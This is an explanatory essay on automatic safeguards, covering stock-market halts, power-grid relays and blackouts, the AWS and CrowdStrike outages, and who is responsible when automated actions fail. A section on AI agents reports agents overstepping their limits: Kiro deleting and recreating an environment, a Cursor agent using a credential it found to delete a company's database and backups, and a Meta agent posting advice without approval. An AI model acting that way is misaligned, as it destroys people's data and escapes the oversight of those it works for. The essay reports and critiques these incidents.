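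Suppose a fund closed on Friday at $40 and its holdings are worth $38 a share on Monday morning. The best offer to buy is $20 and the best offer to sell is $40, so the midpoint is $30. With limits 10% either side of the midpoint, the band runs from $27 to $33. A buyer willing to pay the fair price of $38 pushes the fund to its upper limit and causes a pause.

Narrow limits on the price at which a fund could reopen slowed the recovery further. If each reopening could raise the price by only 5%, the fund in this example would need five reopenings to get from $30 back to $38. With a five-minute pause before each, the recovery would take at least 25 minutes, and anyone who sold in the meantime would get too little.

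According to the SEC, the exchanges found that most pauses occurred in securities that had no trade in the opening auction. In July 2016 they changed the rule so that the first band for these securities uses the previous day's closing price. In the example, the band would run from $36 to $44, and the fund could trade at $38 immediately. This fix works best when little has happened overnight. If the fund's holdings had lost a fifth of their value since Friday, Friday's closing price would be misleading.

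Some people in the industry wanted fewer pauses so that buyers and sellers could find the right price themselves. In a survey reported in InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24*, fund providers, market makers and exchange officials broadly agreed that LULD should change but disagreed on how.

### Four days in China

China introduced market-wide halts on 4 January 2016, after a stock market crash the previous summer. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day.

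On the first day, the index was down 5% at 1:12 p.m. and 7% at 1:33, so the market traded for only about six minutes after the 15-minute halt before it closed. On 7 January, the index was down 5% at 9:42 a.m. and 7% at 9:58, with about one minute of trading between the halts. The regulator suspended the scheme on 8 January.

The United States had made a similar mistake in 1997. On 27 October, the Dow fell 350 points, or 4.5%, and trading stopped for half an hour. After it resumed, the index fell another 200 points in 24 minutes, and a second halt closed the market for the day. According to the MWCB Working Group, SEC staff found little sign that buyers were running out when the first halt came. The Dow had fallen by as much on 11 earlier days since 1945. Observers thought the low thresholds, the small gap between them and the prospect of an early close may have encouraged people to sell.

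In 1998, US exchanges raised their thresholds for halting trading to falls of 10%, 20% and 30%. The designers of China's trading halts still chose thresholds close to the ones that had failed in New York, even though Chinese share prices moved more.

Wang, Kim and colleagues conclude in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to new information. If investors already believe that shares are worth 8% less, a halt after a 5% drop gives them no new information. It only postpones the rest of the fall and leaves them time to worry about being unable to sell.

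### The magnet effect

Traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it starts, pushing the price down to the level that triggers it. This magnet effect differs from the earlier cascades because the expectation of an automatic action can help cause that action.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a mathematical model of a market and compared its behaviour with and without a market-wide halt. Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, explains the logic with the help of Hui Chen, one of the researchers:

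1. During a halt, investors can't sell, whatever news arrives.
2. The more uncertain the news, the less they want to hold shares through the halt, so some sell beforehand.
3. Other investors will take on the extra shares only at a lower price.
4. The lower price brings the market closer to the threshold, which makes a halt more likely and gives the remaining holders more reason to sell.

Investors' expectations about a halt can be self-fulfilling, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose bad news justifies a fall of 5.5%, a fall of 7% triggers a halt, and investors would hold shares through a halt only if prices were another two percentage points lower. If nobody expects a halt, the market falls by 5.5% and stays open. If everybody expects one, they sell towards a fall of 7.5%, and trading stops at 7%.

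The same example suggests why the gap between thresholds matters. After China's first halt, at 5%, a further fall of two percentage points was enough to close the market for the day. In the United States, the first two thresholds are six points apart and the second halt lasts only 15 minutes, so investors' fear of being locked in would have to be much stronger to push prices from the first threshold to the second.

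#### Evidence for it

Chen and his colleagues tested their model on E-Mini trades from 2013 to 2020. They measured the market's distance from the nearest threshold at each moment, then looked at how trading changed as that distance shrank. Prices became more volatile, and the increase was steepest close to the threshold. Large downward moves became more likely relative to upward ones, and trading volume rose.

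This is what the model predicts, but a market close to a threshold has also just fallen a long way. Crises make prices volatile whether or not a halt is near, so the two influences are hard to separate. It helps a little that the 7% halt switches off at 3:25 p.m., because a market down 6% is close to a halt at 3:20 but far from one at 3:30.

*Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order‐driven markets* (Xiang and Lu, 2023) uses more than 30 million observations of trading in Chinese shares around the four halts of January 2016. Prices tended to fall further as the market approached a threshold, even after allowing for the tendency of falling prices to keep falling. The effect was stronger before the halt that closed the market for the day than before the 15-minute one. This supports the theory of a magnet effect, because investors should fear the longer halt more. But all four halts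 happened on two days, so the number of observations overstates how much evidence there is.

#### Evidence against it

China's price limits on single shares may work differently. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) describes a calming influence near the limit, the opposite of a magnet effect. These limits cap how far one share can move without closing the whole market, so a trader stuck in one share can still sell others, which should weaken the fear of being locked in.

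Most of the contrary evidence on market-wide halts comes from March 2020, when the S&P 500 fell by 7% on four separate days as COVID-19 spread. The table uses the MWCB Working Group's figures.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
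| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The Working Group argues that neither the 7% nor the 13% threshold drew the market towards it. On 11 March, the index fell by just over 6% without triggering a halt. After each halt, it fell further but never reached 13%. The argument is stronger for the 13% threshold, because the falls after each halt don't show why the market had reached 7%.

Researchers at the WFE, the exchanges' worldwide trade body, found that people tended to hold back from aggressive trades just before the halts. This evidence bears more directly on the magnet effect, and it suggests the opposite of Chen's results. But three of the four halts began within six minutes of the opening, after the futures had already reached their overnight limit, so traders had little time to rush to sell before trading stopped. On 18 March, the market approached the threshold gradually, over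 about two hours, which makes that halt the only good test of the theory among the four in 2020.

A magnet effect therefore seems likely when thresholds are low and close together and the last halt closes the market for the day. It is unclear whether the present US thresholds produce one. In 2016, an advisory panel to the SEC suggested raising the 7% threshold to 10%, partly because of what happened in China. After seeing the data from March 2020, the only panel member who later joined the Working Group agreed that the change was unnecessary.

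### Did the halts of March 2020 help?

A halt without a magnet effect is not necessarily useful, but the Working Group concluded that the four halts calmed the market "without causing harm". Quoted prices changed less from second to second after trading resumed, and every company in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. WFE's researchers also found that selling pressure eased and prices became more informative.

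One weakness of both studies is that exchanges took part in studying their own rules, but a bigger one is that nobody knows how those days would have gone without halts. Prices usually swing most in the first minutes of the day and then settle, so three of the four mornings might have become calmer anyway. Chen told Vereckey that he saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" before the halts and that the market would probably have been fine without them. In his view, the four halts were false triggers, set off by large falls in a market that was still working.

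The halt on 16 March is the hardest to defend. It began one second after the market opened, before most S&P 500 companies had completed their opening auctions. A critic in IFLR's *PRIMER* objected that it makes no sense to hold an auction, stop trading and then wait 15 minutes for another auction. He suggested measuring the fall from the morning's opening price instead of the previous close, but the exchanges did not change the rule. His suggestion would prevent a halt over news that traders had absorbed overnight, but it would also let the market open 6% down and fall almost another 7% without a halt.

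Chen would rather have regulators look for direct signs of trouble, such as disorderly trading, than rely on price alone. This would tie halts more closely to the emergencies they are meant for. It would also make halts harder to predict, which might weaken the magnet effect, since traders can't rush to trade ahead of a threshold they can't see. But investors would lose a simple rule they can check for themselves, and officials would have to decide in advance what counts as disorderly.

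The length of a halt and how it ends also matter. Winkelmann (2025) reports that circuit breakers in E-Mini futures delay the move to a new price, and that prices then systematically overshoot the level the news justifies.

### Halts caused by technical errors

On 24 January 2023, a mistake at the New York Stock Exchange caused many trading pauses unrelated to news. Staff had left a backup system running, so when the main system started, it treated the day's opening auctions as already finished. More than 250 shares, including some of the largest US companies, began trading without the auction that normally sets the opening price. Some prices swung wildly, and LULD paused trading in those shares. The exchange later cancelled many of the trades under its rule on "clearly erroneous" prices.

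LULD probably limited the damage that morning, because the prices were wrong. On 3 June 2024, the fault was in the price bands themselves. A software problem at the data processor that calculates the bands for NYSE-listed shares led to pauses in about 40 stocks. Class A shares of Berkshire Hathaway, which normally cost more than $600,000 each, appeared at $185.10. The exchange cancelled all trades in those shares at or below $603,718.30 during the minute or so before the pause.

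All exchanges use the same bands for a given share, which normally keeps them consistent but means that a faulty band can pause the share everywhere at once. This is a common-cause failure, like the shared communications fault behind the false Nevada earthquake alert. The market-wide halts have a similar weakness because they rely on a single index, the S&P 500. The Working Group therefore recommended that the company behind the index arrange for a separate organisation to calculate it independently.

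Cancelling a trade doesn't fully return traders to where they were before the error. Suppose someone buys a share at a mistaken low price and sells it minutes later at the normal one. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, that person has sold a share they don't own and must buy another, perhaps at a loss.

When a halt reaches some markets later than others, exchanges must also decide whether the late trades stand. In March 2020, about 5,000 options trades went through after the halts had begun, and the exchanges cancelled them. CME staff stopped futures trading by hand after hearing about each halt on a conference call, which took about a minute. About 4,400 futures contracts traded in those minutes, and CME let all the trades stand. An investor who had bought an option and sold a future to hedge it could therefore have had the option trade cancelled and been left with the future. Under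 NYSE's current rules, any option trade made after a market-wide halt begins is void.

### The revised rules in 2025 and 2026

The exchanges changed several rules after 2015 and 2020. If a reopening auction on NYSE's main exchange for funds would produce a price outside the permitted range, software now extends the halt by five minutes and widens the range. In March 2020, funds on exchanges that already did this were less likely to pause again soon after a market-wide halt than funds on Nasdaq, which didn't. The comparison is imperfect because the exchanges list different funds. Nasdaq has since adopted the same approach.

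Since October 2020, CME has reopened futures ten minutes into a 15-minute market-wide halt, so that share traders can see a price for the whole market before they resume. This should help with the problem funds had in 2015, when there were too few other prices to compare theirs with. The SEC made the market-wide rules permanent in 2022. Exchanges must now join industry-wide tests and send the SEC an analysis of any halt.

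The market came close to another halt in April 2025, after the US government announced new tariffs. The S&P 500 lost about 6% on 4 April, roughly a percentage point short of the 7% threshold. Traders were aware of the thresholds. Newsquawk's *US Equity Market Circuit Breakers*, a page from a financial news service, listed the levels at which E-Mini futures would stop the following Monday, starting at 4,755.25. The market still wasn't drawn into a halt, which counts slightly against a strong magnet effect.

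Pauses in single shares rose by 22.5% in 2025, to 10,763. About 65% were in smaller companies' shares priced at $3 or more, which make up 41% of the securities that LULD covers. The roughly 4,000 exchange-traded products, which caused so much trouble in 2015, together averaged only about two pauses a day, though that was more than three times the 2024 average. A yearly average is also a poor guide to how they would trade on another morning like 24 August.

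The LULD Plan Operating Committee, made up of the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulator, concluded from these figures that the price bands needed no adjustment. The figures cover how often shares hit their limits and trading paused, but not what happened to prices afterwards, so they can't be used to tell how many pauses stopped a disorderly fall and how many only delayed a justified one.

The overnight limits due to start in December are looser. The SEC approved a band that runs from 20% below the lower of two prices, the day's official close and the last sale before 7:45 p.m., to 20% above the higher one. If a share closes at $25 and drops to $22 by 7:45 p.m., its band for the night runs from $17.60 to $30. The band doesn't move with the price. Trading doesn't pause automatically at night, but if the listing exchange chooses to halt a share, the halt lasts for the rest of the overnight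 session.

This design avoids reopening a share at 2 a.m., when there may be too few buyers for a sensible auction, but investors who want to sell after an overnight halt have to wait until at least 4 a.m. The overnight bands end then so that prices can respond freely to company announcements, and the daytime bands don't begin until 9:30. The exchanges plan to include overnight trading in their quarterly reports and to use the results to propose a permanent version.

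## Automatic protection in power grids and computer networks

Stock exchanges borrowed the term "circuit breaker" from electrical engineering, where it means a switch that cuts off the current when something goes wrong. On a high-voltage grid, a device called a protective relay signals the switch to open. The relay acts much faster than a trading pause, without needing human approval.

A relay measures the current, voltage or frequency at one point on the grid and compares it with a setting that engineers chose in advance. If the measurement stays beyond the setting for longer than a chosen delay, the relay trips, meaning it opens the circuit breaker. For example, a relay might disconnect a power station when the voltage has stayed above 440 kilovolts (kV) for one second. Without a delay, the relay would also trip during brief, harmless spikes, but a long delay would leave the equipment exposed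 to the high voltage.

Short circuits must be cut off almost immediately. *Incident Review*, published by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes a line that short-circuited six times in 82 seconds in July 2024. Each time, the protection system cut the current within 42 to 66 milliseconds, whereas a person takes about 200 milliseconds just to react to a flash of light.

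Each relay protects one piece of equipment, but disconnecting that equipment changes the voltage and frequency elsewhere on the grid. If the change exceeds the settings of other relays, they trip too. The same kind of feedback drove the flash crashes, when each firm's sensible precaution made the market more dangerous for the others.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, the power systems of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. More than 50 million people lost electricity, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The panel's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes the collapse as the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage.

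Voltage depends partly on reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and connected equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby. That day, many Spanish wind and solar plants were absorbing it in a fixed proportion to the electricity they generated, whatever the voltage. A plant therefore absorbed less when it generated less, and when a relay disconnected it, it stopped absorbing reactive power altogether and the voltage rose for the plants still connected.

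A standard approximation gives the size of the rise:

voltage rise = voltage × (reactive power no longer absorbed / short-circuit capacity)

Short-circuit capacity measures how well the grid resists voltage changes at a given point. Suppose a group of plants generates 355 megawatts (MW) and absorbs a fifth as much reactive power, 71 units, at a point where the short-circuit capacity is 5,000 units. Disconnecting the plants raises the voltage of a 400 kV line by about 5.7 kV. Three such trips would raise it from 418 kV to 435 kV, the most that Spain allowed. The figures for reactive power and short-circuit capacity are invented, but the 355 MW and 418 kV match the first big trip of the day.

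The trouble began earlier, with two periods in which power and voltage swung up and down across the grid. Operators in Spain and France calmed the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, as their agreed procedure required. But these steps left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage.

The table combines ENTSO-E's figures with the more precise timings in Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*.

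| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Small wind and solar plants lose 208 MW. Local networks draw 317 MW more from the grid, partly because rooftop solar panels disconnect |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, cutting off 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz trip, cutting off 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces trip, cutting off 928 MW |
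| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:20.5 | The link to Morocco trips |
| 12:33:21.5 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France trips and both national systems collapse |

The changes in the first four rows add up to about 2,500 MW over 78 seconds. Digital Substation, a trade publication, puts unserved demand at 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. By 12:33:18, the grid had lost the equivalent of only about 8% of that demand, and it lost everything else within the next six seconds.

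#### Which devices worked correctly

The panel found plants whose relays did not work as the rules required. Some had voltage settings below the legal limits, and others tripped instantly when they should have waited for a spike to pass. The Granada transformer tripped while the 400 kV grid was at 417.9 kV, which is within the normal European range of 380 to 420 kV. Its relay was measuring the voltage on the transformer's other side, where the plants were connected. In its first report, in October 2025, the panel couldn't explain the Badajoz trips or most of the trips in the next two seconds.

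Even correct settings would have left very little margin. Spain let its grid run at up to 435 kV for short periods, but required power stations to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. A plant with the lower limit could therefore follow the rules and still disconnect at a voltage the grid was allowed to reach.

The last automatic defence, a load-shedding scheme, worked as designed but still failed. When power stations disconnect and the grid's frequency falls, the scheme cuts off some customers so that demand matches the remaining supply. Engineers had designed it for a shortage of generation, and it couldn't bring down the high voltage. Cutting off customers tends to raise voltage further because it reduces the load on the lines.

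*Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, rejects the popular explanation that the blackout happened because solar and wind plants lack the heavy spinning machinery whose inertia steadies a grid. It quotes the panel's finding that even much higher inertia would not have kept Spain's grid synchronised with the rest of Europe's. The renewable plants could have adjusted their reactive power to the voltage, but nobody had required them to. Spain's grid operator had identified this gap and was waiting for regulators to approve new rules. Some conventional power stations also did less to control the voltage than they should have.

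More automation might have helped. Spain's operators had shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, but had to connect them by hand. Minutes earlier, they had disconnected some of them when the oscillations briefly pulled the voltage down. At 12:32, about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and the operators had no time to decide whether to connect the rest and then do it. The panel recommends switching the reactors automatically, checking relay settings more strictly, and adopting a defence plan that reacts to fast voltage changes.

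Restoring power took up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. Several attempts to restart regions from their own power stations failed, so operators had to reconnect them through neighbouring regions.

### The 2003 blackout in North America

About 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power on 14 August 2003. A joint US–Canadian task force traced the start to Ohio, where overgrown trees short-circuited several high-voltage lines. Their current shifted to other lines, including the Sammis–Star line. Relays there treated the heavy current and low voltage as a distant short circuit and disconnected the line, although it had no fault. Its load moved to other lines, and the failure spread across the region within minutes.

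The relays were reacting to overloaded lines and low voltage, almost the opposite of Spain's problem. Human review could also have made a difference in 2003, because operators had about an hour between the first of these line failures and the rapid cascade. But the alarm software in the Ohio control room had stopped working, and they didn't realise how serious the situation was. In Spain, only 24 seconds passed between the Granada trip and the separation from France.

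### When data centres leave the grid together

The line that short-circuited six times in July 2024 was part of the grid serving northern Virginia, which has many data centres. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July, a lightning-protection device on the line failed. The line's relays disconnected it and then tried several times to reconnect it, because many faults, such as a branch touching a wire, clear by themselves. This fault was permanent, so each attempt caused another short circuit and another dip in voltage.

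Data centres have batteries that take over when the voltage dips, and most can return to the grid once it recovers. But many were also set to move the whole site to backup power after repeated dips, typically three within a minute, and to keep it there until someone reconnected it by hand. In one incident, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at once. In total, the grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand, all of it from data centres, and much of it did not return for hours.

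Trying to reconnect a line is sensible, and so is switching to backup power when the supply looks unreliable. Engineers at different companies chose these rules, and the combination surprised grid operators. If the third attempt to reconnect the line had come about 45 seconds later, the first dip would no longer have counted towards the three that triggered the switch to backup power. NERC recommends considering such equipment when setting the timing of reconnection.

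The grid handled the 2024 incident easily. Frequency rose only from 60 to 60.047 hertz, and operators brought the voltage back down by disconnecting equipment that supports it. Power Magazine points out that a data centre's own records wouldn't show any of this as a problem, since its computers kept running as intended.

A larger event followed on 22 July 2026. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and several other states, reports that a mechanical failure took a line out of service at 7:56 a.m. and that data centres using 2,970 MW moved to backup power. The sudden loss of demand raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW of demand to drop off the grid. The net loss was about 3,800 MW, making this the largest such event PJM has had. PJM rebalanced the grid within nine minutes.

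That second group makes the 2026 event a small cascade. Each megawatt in the first group led to about 0.37 more in the second. This is higher than the peak ratio of 0.2 estimated for crypto liquidations on Hyperliquid, though the comparison is rough. The chain died out, but the ratio could rise as companies build more data centres in the same area.

PJM's Emanuel Bernabeu said the data centres were "too sensitive" and should have stayed connected, because the grid had cleared the fault normally. Solar and wind equipment once had the same problem, and PJM introduced voluntary guidelines for it in 2019. Six days before the July event, the US energy regulator FERC had ordered NERC to write binding rules for data centres. The first set is due by the end of 2026, but PJM does not expect the requirement to stay connected through brief disturbances until 2027.

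### Amazon's outage of October 2025

Computer networks also rely on automatic protection, and software can remove a healthy server just as a relay can disconnect a working power station. Such removals contributed to a long outage on 19 and 20 October 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies. The main account is AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. No outside investigator has tested it as ENTSO-E's panel tested the grid operators' accounts, but it is detailed and unflattering to the company.

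The outage began with DNS, the system that tells computers the address of an online service. AWS has one program that writes lists of addresses and three copies of another program that install them, so that the work continues if one copy fails. Late on 19 October, these safeguards got in each other's way:

1. One copy checked that its list was newer than the list in use, then ran into unusual delays.
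2. Meanwhile, a second copy installed a much newer list.
3. The slow copy finally installed its own list, which was now badly out of date, over the new one.
4. The second copy began its routine clean-up and deleted old lists, including the one that had just gone live.

At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, all addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on, disappeared in AWS's northern Virginia region. The deletion also left the records in a state that stopped all three copies of the software that installs address lists from installing a new one. Running three copies protects against one failing, but all three wrote to the same record. Engineers found the cause by 12:38 a.m. and had restored the addresses by 2:25.

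The recovery then caused further problems. AWS's servers must regularly confirm their status with a management system, and many had lost contact during the outage. When the database returned, these servers all had to re-register. They sent so many requests that the requests expired before the system could finish them, and the system put them back in the queue. AWS had no procedure for this. Engineers limited the incoming work and restarted machines from 4:14, and all the servers had re-registered by 5:28.

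Next, the automatic health checks began removing working equipment. New servers were going into service before their network settings had arrived, so they alternately failed and passed the checks and kept moving in and out of use. The extra work slowed the checking system, which triggered a stronger safeguard that removed more capacity. Some customers had too few servers left for their traffic. Engineers switched off this safeguard at 9:36 a.m., and the working equipment returned to service and the connection errors stopped. They switched it on again at 2:09 p.m.

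AWS says it will limit how much capacity the health checks can remove at once. Suppose a website has ten servers and needs six. If faulty checks remove five, the site is overloaded, but with a limit of three it keeps seven, which is enough. If five servers really have failed, however, the limit keeps two of them in use and some visitors get errors. The limit is usually still worthwhile, because the broken servers harm only the requests sent to them.

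### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike sells security software that watches computers for signs of attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it released an update that crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. New versions of the software went first to CrowdStrike's own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. "Rapid Response Content", which the software uses to recognize new threats, went straight to customers' machines. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* notes that these rapid updates didn't go through the same tests and reviews.

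The fault was that the update used 21 pieces of information but the program on each computer supplied only 20. According to The Hacker News (2024), earlier tests and updates had accepted any value for the 21st, so nobody noticed that it was missing. When the new update required a specific value, the program read past the end of its data and Windows crashed. An automatic check should have blocked the update, but a bug let it through.

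CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. This protected computers that hadn't yet received it but did not repair those that had already crashed. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) says that about 99% of its Windows installations were online again by 29 July, ten days after the update.

Sending a security update immediately can be right if attackers are already exploiting a weakness. But the CrowdStrike update was meant to gather information about possible new attack techniques, so an hour's delay would probably have done little harm. CrowdStrike has since promised to send rapid updates to a small group of machines first and to give customers more control over when the updates arrive.

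Haste may also have contributed to a wave of outages in November 2026, which affected Microsoft services, US banks and the National Security Agency's internal network. Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*, reports that staff were hurrying to fix security flaws that AI had found, and that some of the fixes caused failures. Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, says that banks and the agency gave Congress a similar explanation. These accounts are early and second-hand. People, rather than automated systems, seem to have ordered the fixes, but the pressure to skip tests is the same, and it grows as AI finds flaws faster.

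### AI agents with permission to make repairs

AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks, can now make repairs themselves. The best-known dispute over such a repair concerns Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Four people told the Financial Times that AWS engineers let Kiro make changes that led to a 13-hour disruption in December 2025, and that the agent had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. PC Gamer's *The engineers let the AI resolve an issue without intervention* quotes an AWS employee who called this and another outage "small but entirely foreseeable". Landymore, in *Amazon's Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages*, adds that the agents had the same permissions as human operators, and that the engineers hadn't asked a second person to approve the changes.

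Amazon rejects this account. It blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and says the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one region. No customers contacted the company about it. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system*, Amazon called the involvement of AI tools "a coincidence" and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them. Amazon also says Kiro normally asks for authorisation, but the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

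The two accounts are largely compatible, since the agent could have chosen a drastic repair and the permissions could have allowed it to go ahead. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have done the same damage, but this doesn't show that a person would have chosen to. Amazon responded by introducing mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which suggests that it saw a weakness in acting before review.

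In April 2026, PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. According to founder Jer Crane's account in The Indian Express' *No warning, no confirmation*, the agent was doing a routine task when a login credential didn't match. It found another credential elsewhere in the system and used it to delete the company's live database and backups in nine seconds. PocketOS recovered only part of the data.

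Crane's report of the deletion is credible because the failure happened at his own company, but he also has an interest in blaming his suppliers. He quotes a "confession" in which the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what happened inside the system. The missing safeguards are easier to establish. Crane says the credential had no limits on what it could delete and the deletion required no confirmation.

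An agent can also make things worse without changing anything itself. Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* describes how, in March 2026, an agent posted wrong technical advice on an internal forum without the approval of the employee who had consulted it. Another employee followed the advice, and for almost two hours engineers could see company and user data they had no permission to view. Meta said that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response" and that further checks by the engineer would have prevented the problem. As in a review-first response, a person had to act before anything changed, but that person didn't check the advice.

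These cases are too few to show whether agents make more mistakes than engineers. None became a chain reaction like those in Spain or at AWS, and only Kiro's task was clearly a repair.

### Why engineers don't remove the protection

The Iberian blackout stopped at the French border because automatic protection worked. At 12:33:21.5, relays on the lines between France and Spain detected that the two grids had fallen out of step and disconnected the lines. France lost about 7 MW of demand and one nuclear power station tripped. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) reports no significant disturbance in the rest of Europe. Nobody knows how far the collapse would have spread without the relays, but operators would have had about two seconds to notice the problem and open the lines themselves.

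Relays also make recovery possible. A short circuit can destroy a large transformer, which may take a year or more to replace. Spain had its power back within 16 hours partly because most of its equipment had disconnected before it was damaged. If the relays had kept that equipment connected to maintain supply, the blackout might have lasted months.

These benefits are hard to weigh against the harm because successes leave little record. ENTSO-E's panel wrote 472 pages about one failure, whereas a relay that clears a short circuit in 50 milliseconds may cause only a flicker. The six faults in Virginia are on record only because the data centres' reaction prompted NERC to investigate.

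People can sometimes do without automatic protection for a while. AWS engineers switched off one safeguard for four and a half hours, and service improved. They could do this because a faulty server left in use produces errors but doesn't start a fire. AWS also switched off its DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the fault. But that automation maintains hundreds of thousands of records, so staff can't do its work for long.

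The case for letting an AI agent act first is much weaker than the case for relays. Nothing in the accounts of the Kiro and PocketOS incidents suggests that either repair was urgent. Asking a colleague to approve the change might have taken a few minutes, while the short circuits in Virginia each lasted less than a tenth of a second.

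## Who answers for an automatic action

Disputes over blame are common after an automatic action goes wrong, because several people and organisations each control one part of it. The dispute about Amazon's coding agent Kiro is one example.

Answering for harm can mean explaining what happened, accepting blame, paying compensation or preventing a repeat. These duties can fall on different people. A supplier might have to pay for an injury that nobody could have foreseen, and a police chief might owe the public an explanation without being at fault.

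### Six parties, and what each controlled

Blame usually depends on what someone controlled and what they knew. The table covers both for a camera alert that sends armed police to a school. The integrator is the company or department that connects the cameras, the software and the people who receive alerts.

| Party | What it controls | What it knows or could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor maker | Image quality | How the camera performs in poor light, but perhaps not that anyone will use it to look for guns |
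| Model vendor | Training images and the detection threshold | How often the software flags harmless objects in tests |
| Integrator | Who receives an alert, and whether a cancellation reaches them all | How the parts behave together, if it tests them |
| Public agency | Whether to use the system, and what an alert sets off | How many of its own alerts have been false |
| Operator | Whether to approve or cancel one alert | What a picture or a few seconds of video show |
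| Officer on the scene | How to approach the person | What the dispatcher said |

The officer has the most control over whether someone gets hurt but may know the least about the alert. At Kenwood High School, the report that reached the officers did not mention that the software's detection was uncertain.

The agency is the hardest party to excuse, because it chose the system and the response, and it soon has its own record of false triggers. If more than 99% of a district's alerts are false, as the Kenwood students' lawsuit alleges, the district's managers can't call the next false alert unforeseeable. The vendor may understand the errors better, but it doesn't decide whether armed officers respond to an alert.

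An organisation that fills several roles has fewer others to blame. Google writes the software for its Android earthquake alerts, sets the thresholds and sends the messages, so almost no one else was accountable when the system falsely warned people in São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that sometimes nobody has enough control over a machine to deserve the blame for what it does. He starts from the ordinary rule that the operator answers for harm a machine causes when it behaves as the manual describes, because the operator could know what to expect. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer answers.

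Machines that learn don't fit this rule. Engineers can inspect an ordinary program line by line, but a neural network stores what it has learned as numbers that they can't read directly, so they can only test it. If the machine keeps learning in use, it also changes after the tests. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can then predict a particular action, and Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame either for it.

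One of Matthias's examples is software that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this meant accepting more false diagnoses. Matthias says the programmer can't justly be blamed for those if everyone knew the machine's limits beforehand. Requiring an expert to check each diagnosis wouldn't help, because the software is meant for places that have no expert. The designers of a weapon detector likewise accept more false alarms when they set it to flag anything that could be a gun, but schools can usually find someone to look at the picture.

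#### Objections to the gap

One objection is that people are often responsible for harm even when they can predict only how often it will happen. A haulage company that sends out lorries with worn brakes doesn't know which one will crash, but it is still to blame when one does. Matthias rejects this kind of reply because knowing that 97% of lifts work well doesn't rule out a particular error. That is true, but a manager can see that a response is too dangerous given the number of errors expected, without predicting any particular one.

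The argument also applies to fewer emergency systems than it may seem. Trading halts and most relays follow fixed rules. A weapon detector is a neural network, but its supplier can stop it learning and test each version on pictures of students holding phones and snacks. Nobody could have predicted the alert about Taki Allen, but these tests would show roughly how often similar alerts will happen.

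Designers also choose how much control to leave to people. Matthias says that supervision is often impossible because the machine is too fast or knows more than its operator, and that society can't do without such machines. Both points hold for a protective relay, but not for a drone that could wait ten seconds for a pilot's approval. An agency that gives up this control unnecessarily is responsible for that choice.

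Victims can be compensated even when nobody is to blame. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but he notes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society can share the cost through taxes and insurance.

Some gaps in responsibility arise because evidence is missing, rather than because nobody had control. After the mistaken evacuation alert in Los Angeles, nobody could reproduce the error or establish whose software or equipment had caused it. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to work out who was responsible. Better records could close this kind of gap, whatever philosophers conclude about responsibility for learning machines.

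### The moral crumple zone

Matthias worries that nobody will deserve the blame, while Elish (2019) worries that the wrong person will get it. *Moral Crumple Zones* argues that the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for an accident and so protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

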